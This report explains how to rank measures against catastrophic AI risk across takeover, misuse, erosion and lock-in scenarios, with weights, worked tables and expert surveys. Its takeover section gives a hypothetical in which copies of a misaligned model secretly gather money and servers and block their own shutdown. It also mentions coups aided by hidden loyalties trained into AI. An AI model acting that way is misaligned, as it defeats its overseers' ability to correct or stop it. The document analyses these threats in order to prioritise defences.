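# Ranking AI risk interventions across takeover, misuse, erosion and lock-in scenarios

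## What it means to rank AI risk measures across scenarios

Ranking AI risk measures across scenarios is a way to decide which efforts against catastrophic AI risk to support first when nobody knows which catastrophe is most likely. A measure is something that people could fund or adopt to reduce the risk, such as research on detecting deception in AI models or monitoring wastewater for engineered viruses. An analyst lists several broad ways advanced AI could end in disaster, estimates how much each measure would help in each of them, and uses the estimates to rank the measures by priority.

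Funders and officials need a ranking because they have to commit money or political effort now, and the experts who might advise them disagree. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using a Delphi study. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 kinds of risk, read one another's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. Each expert also picked the three risks that worried them most for the next five years. Only 26.8% picked the leading risk, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by 23.5% for power centralisation and 22.1% for disinformation. The severity ratings don't give officials a clear first priority for spending either, since the top five risks average between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

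### The four scenarios

In this ranking method, a scenario is one broad way in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, which AI safety researchers often call a threat model. The four scenarios are takeover, misuse, erosion and lock-in. Many other published AI scenarios differ mainly in how fast the technology advances. For example, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four courses that AI progress might take by the end of the decade.

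In a takeover, misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended, seize control from humans. For example, a company might let thousands of copies of a capable model run its data centres while the copies secretly acquire their own money and servers. When the staff try to shut them down, the copies already control enough infrastructure to prevent it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting such behaviour, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather power and resources because they would help achieve it.

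Misuse means using AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In one scenario, a model follows the instructions of a small group with some training in biology and helps them make a virus deadlier. The group releases the virus in several cities, and millions of people die.

In an erosion scenario, humans gradually lose influence over the economy, politics and culture without anyone seizing power. Firms hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the firms that hold back lose customers, and governments come to depend on taxes from automated industry. Thirty years later, elections still take place, but little of importance depends on who wins them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), traces the danger to interactions among social systems that each drift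 away from human control. Saeri and colleagues relay a related argument about why the drift might be hard to stop. Power is spread as widely as it is today partly because economies and states need human labour and consent. Once AI can replace the labour, strikes and votes lose some of their force.

Lock-in means that a small group, a regime or a set of values becomes irreversibly entrenched, including through an AI-assisted power grab. A president could replace soldiers and police with machines that obey only the president's office, and then cancel the next election. No general would be left to refuse the order, and surveillance would allow the regime to break up every protest before it grew. The AI would need no goals of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power among people without acting independently, which separates lock-in from takeover. The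 same paper notes that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. A company with a dominant market share is therefore not yet a case of lock-in.

*Misalignment or misuse?* uses the label "AGI misuse catastrophe" for an outcome that this report classes as lock-in, in which a few humans control artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks) and so gain unparalleled power. The distinction matters for ranking because the remedies differ. For example, a filter that stops strangers from getting weapons advice from a model does not restrain the company or government that owns the model.

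The four scenarios also correspond to camps in the public debate about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public arguments into chains of reasoning and counts the speakers who made each one. Eight speakers held that the danger is human misuse, since AI systems are tools without a will of their own. A funder who accepted only their view would spend almost nothing on preventing takeover. Seven warned that concentrated AI power would enable authoritarian control. Four thought the real risk was social and economic harm, such as lost jobs and rising inequality, and considered catastrophe from AGI speculative or remote.

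### The robustness table

The analyst's working tool is the robustness table, which has a row for each measure and a column for each scenario. Before anyone has made an estimate, it looks like this:

| | Takeover | Misuse | Erosion | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | | | | |
| **Measure 1** | | | | |
| **Measure 2** | | | | |
| **Measure 3** | | | | |

Each cell in a measure's row shows its effect, which is the percentage of that scenario's expected loss that the measure removes for a fixed budget. Expected loss is the probability of the scenario multiplied by how bad it would be. The effect is negative if the measure does harm. The budget has to be the same in every row, or the most expensive measure would tend to look best just because more was spent on it.

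The Delphi study gives a rough idea of what an effect looks like. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts for the chance of catastrophe by 2030 twice, once under business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". For power centralisation, the average estimate fell from 18% to 11%, a cut of about two fifths. For competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, it fell from 16.6% to about 7%, a cut of nearly three fifths. These figures cannot go straight into a robustness table, because the experts judged an unspecified package of policies and, as the researchers acknowledge, may each have pictured a different one. The threshold for catastrophe was also fairly low, at a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. But the figures show the kind of difference the table is meant to record, since the same general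 effort reduces some risks more than others.

The top row holds the weights. A scenario's weight is its share of total expected loss:

weight = (probability × badness of the scenario) ÷ (sum of probability × badness over all four scenarios)

The four weights therefore sum to one. With the weights and effects in place, the analyst can work out a measure's expected value:

expected value = sum, over the four scenarios, of (weight × effect)

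Because the weights are shares of the total loss, the result is the percentage of the expected loss in the table that the measure would remove for the given budget.

The overall size of the risk cancels out of the ranking, though it still matters for how much to spend on AI risk at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces well-known personal estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe: 50% from Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a training technique behind ChatGPT, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. If the two filled in the weight row identically and agreed on the effects, they would rank every measure identically. They could also differ sharply on the weights, and you couldn't tell from their overall estimates. Amodei's figure includes intentional misuse, so it already adds up more than one scenario.

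*AI Clarity* (Bullock, Katzke and colleagues, 2024) lists three things on which people in AI governance disagree: how large the existential risk is, what share of it each threat model accounts for, and which strategies would reduce it. The first disagreement does not affect the ranking. The second is about the weights and the third is about the effects, so two people who rank measures differently can find out which numbers they disagree on.

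### Three ways to choose

Funding whatever works best in the most likely scenario ignores most of a filled table. It is the simplest way to use the table, and anyone who plans from a single forecast does it, often without noticing. But a rarer and much worse scenario may carry more expected loss than the most likely one. The approach also leaves the planner exposed if the forecast is wrong. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation study, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) regard this exposure as the standing weakness of any policy built around a best guess.

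Another way is to maximise expected value over all four scenarios, which uses every number in the table. Lempert and colleagues criticise this approach but accept that, where its assumptions hold, it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision. They object that nobody can know the likelihood of the events that will shape the distant future, and that experts consistently underestimate how often they will be surprised. In a dispute with many parties, such as the one over climate policy, each side also has a motive to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wanted.

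The remaining option is to look for robust measures, which work acceptably well in most scenarios and do serious harm in none. Todd starts from roughly this preference when listing priorities in *What would actually reduce AI risk*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar thinking to American national strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would prioritize measures that avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes.

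Ranking measures by expected value can give a different order from ranking them by robustness. A specialist measure has a large effect in one scenario and little effect in the others. If that scenario carries enough weight, the specialist measure has a higher expected value than a robust measure with modest effects in every scenario, but it achieves almost nothing if one of the other three scenarios occurs. A measure can even have the highest expected value while doing serious harm in one scenario, provided that scenario's weight is small.

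The choice between the robust measure and the specialist one depends largely on how far one trusts the scenario weights. If the weights rest on good evidence, choosing the robust measure means accepting more expected loss in return for a kind of insurance. If they are guesses, so is the specialist measure's lead. Choosing for robustness still involves judgements of probability, because somebody has to decide which scenarios to include, and treating them all equally is itself a way of weighting them.

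### Where the approach comes from

Scenario planning began in defence. The management magazine strategy+business traces it to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young analyst at RAND, told short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business. In 1967 two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. Shell's version of the results described two worlds, one of steady growth and free trade and one of protectionism and constrained oil supplies. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) reports that Wack argued for scenarios because he thought forecasts tend to fail when they are needed most, at the major shifts that make whole strategies obsolete.

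Wack later claimed that the 1972 scenarios had allowed Shell to foresee the oil price shock of 1973–74, and management writers made the story famous. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, is much more skeptical and refers to "mythologization". It documents that Shell also used scenarios to persuade, both by alerting Western governments to the threat from oil-exporting countries and by presenting a future in which oil companies still had a leading and virtuous role. This history gives some reason to be suspicious of any set of scenarios, since the people who choose the futures may have an interest in which ones get attention.

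RAND also produced the more mathematical branch. Lempert and Popper date its beginnings to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on problems such as climate change and the move of eastern European countries to market economies. They came to describe these as problems of deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. The 2003 study adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Lempert and colleagues admired scenario planning for making people take several futures seriously, but objected that it usually stops at three or four stories and offers no systematic way to compare possible responses. Their procedure, Robust Decision Making, uses computers to test strategies against hundreds to millions of futures. The robustness table is a much smaller tool that keeps the handful of stories and adds a systematic comparison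 of responses.

The research organisation Convergence Analysis made the case for applying scenarios to AI risk. In *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, Katzke (2024) argues that neither AI experts nor skilled forecasters have predicted AI reliably. In a large survey, AI experts gave widely differing answers, which shifted with the wording of the questions. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar past events, but there are no events similar to the arrival of transformative AI. A later tournament brought together domain experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, but after months of debate the two groups still had not converged on the risk of extinction from AI.

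All this evidence dates from before February 2024, and some of it is open to challenge. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, one reader cited a superforecaster in the later tournament who had noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. If that is right, the failure to converge may reflect who took part more than the limits of forecasting.

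Katzke's conclusion withstands the objection because it is moderate. Katzke argues that planners should use scenarios to complement forecasts and should not rely on a single predicted future. Katzke expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners will have to judge which scenarios are likelier. They therefore still need forecasts to weight the scenarios, but an error in one forecast no longer determines the whole plan. Governments have begun to plan similarly. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers policymakers five futures against which to test their assumptions.

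### The steps in order

A full ranking takes eight steps, and the later ones often send the analyst back to the earlier ones.

1. Choose the set of scenarios and settle where one ends and the next begins.
2. Give each scenario a weight, from estimates of its probability and its badness.
3. Estimate the effect of every measure in every scenario, for the same budget.
4. Pick out the measures that help in most of the scenarios, and check that they help for reasons that would hold in each.
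5. Look for sign reversals, where a measure helps in one scenario and does harm in another.
6. Combine the estimates into a ranking, by expected value or by one of the other decision rules, some of which need no weights.
7. Where a robust measure competes with a specialist one, work out how heavy the specialist's scenario would have to be for the two to change places.
8. Vary the weights and effects to see whether the order holds, and revise the table as evidence comes in.

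## Choosing the set of scenarios

The scenarios should have little overlap and few gaps, so that the robustness table counts no catastrophe twice and omits no serious one. They should also differ in which measures work against them. If each measure works as well against one scenario as against another, scoring the two separately doubles the work and gives a funder no new information. The table also needs an "other" column, because nobody can list every way advanced AI might go wrong.

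An analyst can check whether two columns call for different measures by using a method from *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025). The paper describes six catastrophic risks by seven features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, whether humans or AI systems cause it, and whether it follows a straight causal path or emerges from feedback between many parts of a system. It then matches measures to features, such as customer identity checks to intended harm. It lists gradual loss of control separately from sudden loss of control, partly because the two combine the features differently. The same reasoning justifies separate columns for erosion and takeover.

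One reason to include an "other" column is a 2019 survey that offered researchers five named scenarios. Martin reports in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* that respondents still gave "other" a median probability of 20%. That figure probably overstates what a current set would miss, because some respondents were describing a gradual loss of values, institutions and human abilities, which now has its own column. Others described failures in automated infrastructure, which still have no column. An analyst can leave "other" out, but the weights are then shares of the loss in the named scenarios only, and measures that help against unforeseen scenarios get too little credit.

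Inconvenient futures are the easiest for planners to leave out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns against basing plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. It adds that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

### Causes and end states

Takeover, misuse, erosion and lock-in overlap, because the first three are causes and lock-in is an end state that each of them can produce. Misaligned AI systems that seized control would presumably keep it. A government might respond to an AI-assisted terrorist attack by adopting surveillance powers that it never gives up. Erosion can also become irreversible.

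Erosion is the hardest of these to picture, because it can happen without anyone wanting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on human labour, which is why strikes work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so most of the economy is people producing things for other people.

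Once that dependence ends, the systems may drift away from what people want, and AI may follow existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do. The drift spreads because a company that profits from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. Eventually, humans can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. In a mild version, they stay fairly rich while the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In a severe version, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

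*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a weak point, because if mass unemployment also meant fewer customers and less investment in AI, progress might stall while people still had enough influence to change course. Kulveit and colleagues answer the more general objection, that people would notice and organise, by arguing that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another. This makes resistance harder, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Erosion still deserves a column because its remedies are different. Kulveit and colleagues hold that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

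Lock-in through human action can come about in several ways:

- **Coup:** A leader or company insider seizes power with the help of AI systems, perhaps through loyalties that someone hid in them during training.
- **Emergency powers:** A government builds mass surveillance to stop terrorists from using AI, and the surveillance outlasts the emergency.
- **Conquest:** A state with a large lead in AI imposes its rule on the others.
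- **Slow entrenchment:** A ruling party or a corporation uses AI to manipulate voters and drown out its critics until no election can remove it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives two reasons why a tyranny that relies on AI might outlast earlier ones. It would not need millions of willing functionaries, and AI systems could provide continuity at moments when regimes have often fallen, such as a dictator's death. Values can also become entrenched. The paper's hypothetical example is AI systems trained in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have noticed.

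### Counting each catastrophe once

To avoid overlap, each catastrophe counts under only one scenario. If a person or group gathered the power that made the outcome permanent, the catastrophe counts as lock-in. Otherwise, it counts under whichever of takeover, misuse and erosion was its first cause, or under "other" if none of them was.

| Catastrophe | Column | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI systems seize control and keep it for good | Takeover | No human group holds the power |
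| A cult releases an AI agent with orders to destroy humanity | Misuse | People chose the harm |
| Automation leaves voters without influence, and nobody can restore it | Erosion | Nobody seized power |
| Automation weakens voters, and a president then abolishes elections for good | Lock-in | A person took the power |
| A government uses a terrorist attack to justify a permanent dictatorship | Lock-in | People concentrated power after the attack |
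| Two states fight a nuclear war because each fears the other's lead in AI | Other | Nobody had to use AI to cause the harm |

In the terrorism case, the deaths from the attack count under misuse, and only the loss from the dictatorship counts under lock-in. The link between the two still appears in the table as an effect. For example, better defences against pandemics have a small positive effect in the lock-in column because they would remove one pretext for a dictatorship.

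The convention allows for more than one catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that there are several independent catastrophic risks, and that people might prevent a catastrophic misuse of AGI for some time but fail to prevent it later, when the technology or the people in charge have changed.

An invented example shows what goes wrong without the convention. Suppose that only four catastrophes are possible: a permanent AI takeover, an engineered pandemic, an irreversible erosion and a coup whose leaders nobody can remove. All four are equally likely and equally bad, so each accounts for a quarter of the expected loss. Three measures are available. One removes 40% of the loss from the takeover, another removes 40% of the loss from the pandemic, and the third removes 40% of the loss from the coup. Each measure therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × 40% = 10% of the total expected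 loss.

Suppose an analyst enters the takeover and the erosion a second time under lock-in, since both are permanent. The table then has six entries for four catastrophes, so lock-in's weight rises from one quarter to one half, and the other three weights fall to one sixth each. If the analyst has coups in mind when filling in the lock-in column, the measure against coups gets 40% in that column and an expected value of 20%. The expected values of the other two measures drop to 6.7% each.

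More careful estimates do not solve the problem. An analyst who notices that coups make up only a third of the lock-in column will enter 13.3% for the measure against coups. The measure against takeovers keeps its 40% in the takeover column and also gets 13.3% in the lock-in column, because it prevents permanent takeovers.

| Expected value of a measure against | Each catastrophe counted once | Double counting, with only coups in mind | Double counting, with careful effects |
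|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Pandemics | 10% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Coups | 10% | 20% | 6.7% |

Three equally good measures now look unequal, and the winner depends on how the analyst happened to read one column heading.

Sorting by outcome alone would also prevent double counting. Martin does this for catastrophes other than AI takeover, with a short series of questions. Do humans go extinct? If so, did weapons kill them, and was it in a war? If humans survive under a permanent social order, is that order obviously horrible? Each catastrophe fits exactly one category, but the categories are less useful for choosing measures. Martin's "decay" category includes both terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons and a society that falls apart because people are addicted to virtual companions. A vaccine stockpile would help with the first but not the second.

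### Other ways to divide the risk

Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risk into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. This division is broad and works well for finding measures, since each source of risk has its own remedies, such as audits and a better safety culture for careless organisations. But the four categories would overlap badly as columns. In an example from the same paper, a race leads a company to spend less on security, someone leaks its model, and a malicious group uses the model to do harm. That disaster would fit in three of the four columns.

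Races and careless companies fit better in the table as reasons why one measure affects risk in several columns. An agreement that slowed a race might reduce takeover risk by giving researchers more time, and misuse risk by giving companies time to secure their models. A race may come before almost every catastrophe, but it is a background condition, so it does not count as the "first cause". Under the convention, that term means the first of the named scenarios to occur.

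Hendrycks and colleagues also classify lock-in as malicious use, calling it "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. But they note that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might reduce terrorism and worsen the concentration of power. A single misuse column would combine that gain and loss into one number, which is a strong reason to give lock-in its own column.

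RAND's list answers a narrower question. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, named the following problems:

1. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back.
2. It might shift the balance of power between countries, in favour of those that adopt it best.
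3. It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
4. It might act as an independent entity beyond human control.
5. The race to build it might make the world unstable, even before anyone succeeds.

Of Mitre's five problems, the third corresponds to misuse and the fourth to takeover. The first could end in lock-in if one country used its weapon to dominate the rest. Erosion has no clear equivalent, and neither does a power grab by a country's own government. These gaps make sense because Mitre offered the list as a way to judge an American defence strategy, but a foundation that copied it into its table would overlook the value of measures that protect voters from their own leaders. The fifth problem also shows a gap in the four scenarios. Mitre warns that a country could strike first after misjudging a rival's AI, and such a war fits none of them.

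### Failures and political settings

Some sets of scenarios describe the political setting in which AI develops rather than how things fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to interfere with them.

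None of the four is a catastrophe in itself, so Barnett and Scher rate how much of each core risk it involves:

| Setting | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| **US National Project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| **Threat of Sabotage** | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the judgements of two researchers who openly favour a halt, and other analysts would fill in some cells differently. The layout is useful whoever fills it in, because it shows how to cross settings with failures. An analyst can work out the expected loss from a failure, such as takeover, by adding up its loss in each setting:

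expected loss from a failure = sum, over the settings, of (probability of the setting × probability of the failure in that setting × its badness there)

An intervention's effect can also vary by setting. For example, outside inspections of AI companies might remove 30% of the takeover loss under Light-Touch, but only 5% under a National Project that keeps most inspectors out. If 60% of the takeover loss arises under Light-Touch and 40% under the National Project, the effect to enter in the takeover column is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%.

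Crossing four settings with four failures takes 16 estimates for every measure, so a table of ten measures needs 160 estimates instead of 40. Some evidence suggests that the extra detail matters. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reports that scenarios within one class of threat vary about as much as scenarios from different classes. A sensible compromise is to cross settings with failures only for measures that depend heavily on who controls AI, and to use a single estimate for the rest.

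The analyst also has to check that no feature of a scenario is really an intervention. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an off switch, and a funder who could help with that should list it as an intervention, in its own row of the table. Convergence Analysis points out that what one actor has to take as fixed, another may be able to change. For example, a small charity can reasonably take an American national project as given, but the White House should treat it as an intervention.

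### Generating scenarios from parameters

An analyst can also generate scenarios more systematically from parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which strategies work, such as how soon AGI arrives. The analyst picks a few possible values for each parameter and treats every combination as a scenario.

Convergence Analysis illustrates this with two parameters. One, from the economist Anton Korinek, is timing: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, or AGI in about five. The other, from Anthropic, is the difficulty of making AI safe: optimistic, intermediate or pessimistic. Together they give nine scenarios. Considering both parameters can lead to a different conclusion than considering either alone. For example, a research programme that needs ten years to produce results is too late if AGI arrives in five, and may be unnecessary if safety turns out to be easy.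 It is most useful if AGI arrives late and safety is hard.

The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values, so it grows very quickly. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through them by hand at around four to six parameters. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield reached it in a study of whether European competition law could still restrain AI companies. They used four parameters with three values each and one with six:

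3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486

*Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an earlier version of Hua and Belfield's analysis, assesses the law against each of six parameters separately instead of working through the combinations. Hua and Belfield expect enforcement to be weaker when AI develops fast, because cases take years, and stronger when computing power is the bottleneck, because regulators can measure and divide it more easily than data or talent. But a planner also needs to know what happens when development is fast and computing power is scarce, and separate assessments do not answer that.

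Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, went far beyond the limit. They used 14 parameters, four of them with four values and ten with three:

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

At one minute per combination, assessing a single measure would take almost 29 years without a break. Kilian and colleagues reduced the combinations to four scenarios. They asked experts to rate every value of every parameter by itself, and received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. They then combined the values in pairs, such as "AGI" with "competitive takeoff", and averaged the two sets of scores. Removing redundant and inconsistent pairs left 1,120. A clustering algorithm sorted these into groups with similar scores. The researchers assigned each value to one of four groups and wrote a story around each.

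The resulting scenarios range from "Balancing Act", in which countries turn inward and AI stays fairly weak, to "Emergence", in which an arms race ends in a sudden leap in AI capability. In between are "Accelerating Change", where technology giants gain power faster than institutions can adapt, and "Shadow Intelligent Networks", where the danger comes from many interacting AI agents.

The procedure is transparent, but its scenarios can't be used directly as columns in a robustness table. The algorithm groups values that experts scored alike on impact and likelihood, which doesn't ensure that different interventions work in different groups. Researchers also choose the number of groups. The experts' views are dated as well. In 2022 they rated advanced AI as likelier to arrive in 20 to 40 years than in under 20, but in 2025 Barnett and Scher wrote that many experts expected human-level systems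 within a few years. Finally, the four scenarios mostly describe settings. "Emergence" could end in takeover or lock-in, so an analyst would still have to pair it with each type of failure.

### Signs of a bad set

The analyst may discover only while filling in the table that every measure has the same effect in two of the columns. Merging those columns leaves every expected value unchanged, because w₁ × effect + w₂ × effect = (w₁ + w₂) × effect. Keeping them separate can make a measure look more robust than it is. If the analyst splits misuse into three columns with identical scores, for example, a measure that works only against misuse helps in three scenarios out of six instead of one out of four.

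A column can also be too broad for the analyst to fill in without asking which version of the scenario is meant. Under misuse, for example, wastewater monitoring might do a lot against an engineered virus, but it does nothing against a cyberattack. If several measures help in one version and not the other, the analyst should split misuse into two columns, but remember that both belong to one family when counting the scenarios in which a measure helps.

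A plausible disaster with no column in the table is hard to notice because it leaves no blank cells. The best check is to collect disasters from other people's lists and try to place each one in a column. War between great powers is the clearest gap in the four scenarios. Barnett and Scher treat it as a core risk, and Martin considers it the biggest threat among the catastrophes that human decisions might cause. A war fought with AI weapons could technically count as misuse, but measures against misuse such as customer checks and chatbot filters would not stop an army. A funder considering measures against war, such as crisis hotlines between militaries, should therefore give war its own column.

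## Giving each scenario a weight

To weight a scenario, the analyst needs its probability and an estimate of how bad it would be. The invented example that runs through the rest of the method starts from these figures:

| Scenario | Probability | Relative loss | Probability × loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeover** | 8% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| **Misuse** | 8% | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| **Erosion** | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
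| **Lock-in** | 6% | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| **Total** | | | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Takeover's weight, for example, is 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 0.40. The relative loss is how bad each scenario would be compared with takeover, which counts as 1. An analyst who enters 0.5 for misuse judges that the average misuse catastrophe would be half as bad as a takeover, and does not have to express either loss in deaths or dollars. Erosion is the most likely scenario in the example, but takeover has a higher weight because it is twice as bad.

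The probabilities add up to only 32%, which is fine because there may be no catastrophe. The example leaves out an "other" column to keep the arithmetic short.

All four probabilities have to cover the same period. A terrorist could release an engineered virus next year, whereas erosion might take decades, so a short period shifts weight from erosion to misuse. The probabilities also have to assume the same baseline, which is the world without the funder's planned spending. The effects in the table are reductions from that baseline.

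### What the surveys measure

A survey published in 2021 collected estimates that come close to being weights. Its organisers wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's future. They then estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause, with "other" as a sixth option. If every existential catastrophe is equally bad, these estimates are already weights.

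Two of the five scenarios were versions of takeover. In one, a single hostile system quickly became powerful enough to dominate the world. In the other, many systems that had learned to seek influence failed together. The third resembled erosion, with AI systems pursuing goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The last two were war and misuse. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other".

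These medians are almost even, but the individual answers varied greatly. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more. The researchers' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The medians also add up to 82.5% at most, so an analyst would have to rescale them before using them as weights. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it had no separate option for a power grab and opinion was already shifting when the researchers answered. By then, 69% of them had become less worried about the single hostile system since entering the field.

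The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is larger and much more recent, but its question is further from the one an analyst needs to answer. For each risk within their own expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, both for business as usual and for a world that makes pragmatic efforts. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Three of the risks roughly match a column of the robustness table:

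| Risk in the Delphi study | Closest scenario | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | Misuse | 21% | 12% |
| **Power centralisation** | Lock-in | 18% | 11% |
| **AI misalignment** | Takeover | about 17% | 9% |

The order of the three is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap for most of their length. The proportions, however, hardly depend on the baseline. Pragmatic efforts nearly halve the sum of the three risks but change each one's share of it by less than three percentage points. Uncertainty about how much governments will do anyway therefore matters less for the relative weights of these three scenarios.

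None of these percentages is a probability of existential catastrophe, because the top level of severity covers everything from a million deaths to threats to humanity's existence. An expert who put 20 points there may have been thinking of a bad pandemic or extinction. A financial loss of 100 billion dollars also reaches the top level, even if nobody dies. The researchers raised that threshold from 10 billion dollars during pilot testing because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the same level may not be equally severe across kinds of harm. For example, worldwide authoritarian lock-in is also in the top level, but they suggest it may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

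Suppose that misuse has a 20% chance of killing more than a million people, but that only a tenth of these disasters would end civilisation and the rest would be 1% as bad. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.01 = 0.0218. An analyst who misread the whole 20% as existential risk would enter 0.20, about nine times too much. The mistake would not cancel out across columns, because scenarios such as takeover have fewer mild versions.

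The 24 percentages also can't be added up to give the chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. The study's five-year horizon is a further problem for erosion. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the top level than a gradual social change doing so.

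Newer figures with a higher threshold come from the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that studies how well people predict. It regularly questions a panel that, as the Forecasting Research Institute described it at the launch, had over 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers from May and June 2026. The panel considered two thresholds:

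| Median expert forecast | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage | 62% | not asked |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 1% | 2% |
| The same catastrophe, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A planner therefore needs a view on how fast AI will progress before using these numbers. A planner who thought the two cases equally likely and ignored everything in between would get 6% by 2100.

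Even at the higher threshold, the forecast combines takeover and misuse, which are separate columns in the robustness table. It also omits most of erosion and lock-in, since people can lose control of their future without a tenth of them dying. The panel answered a separate question about authoritarianism. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This is relevant to lock-in, but countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before, so the probability of lock-in should be lower.

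### When forecasters do not converge

Experts disagree about AI risk far more than a median estimate shows. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at practically zero. In the paper's survey, the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because ignorance lowers concern, or because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

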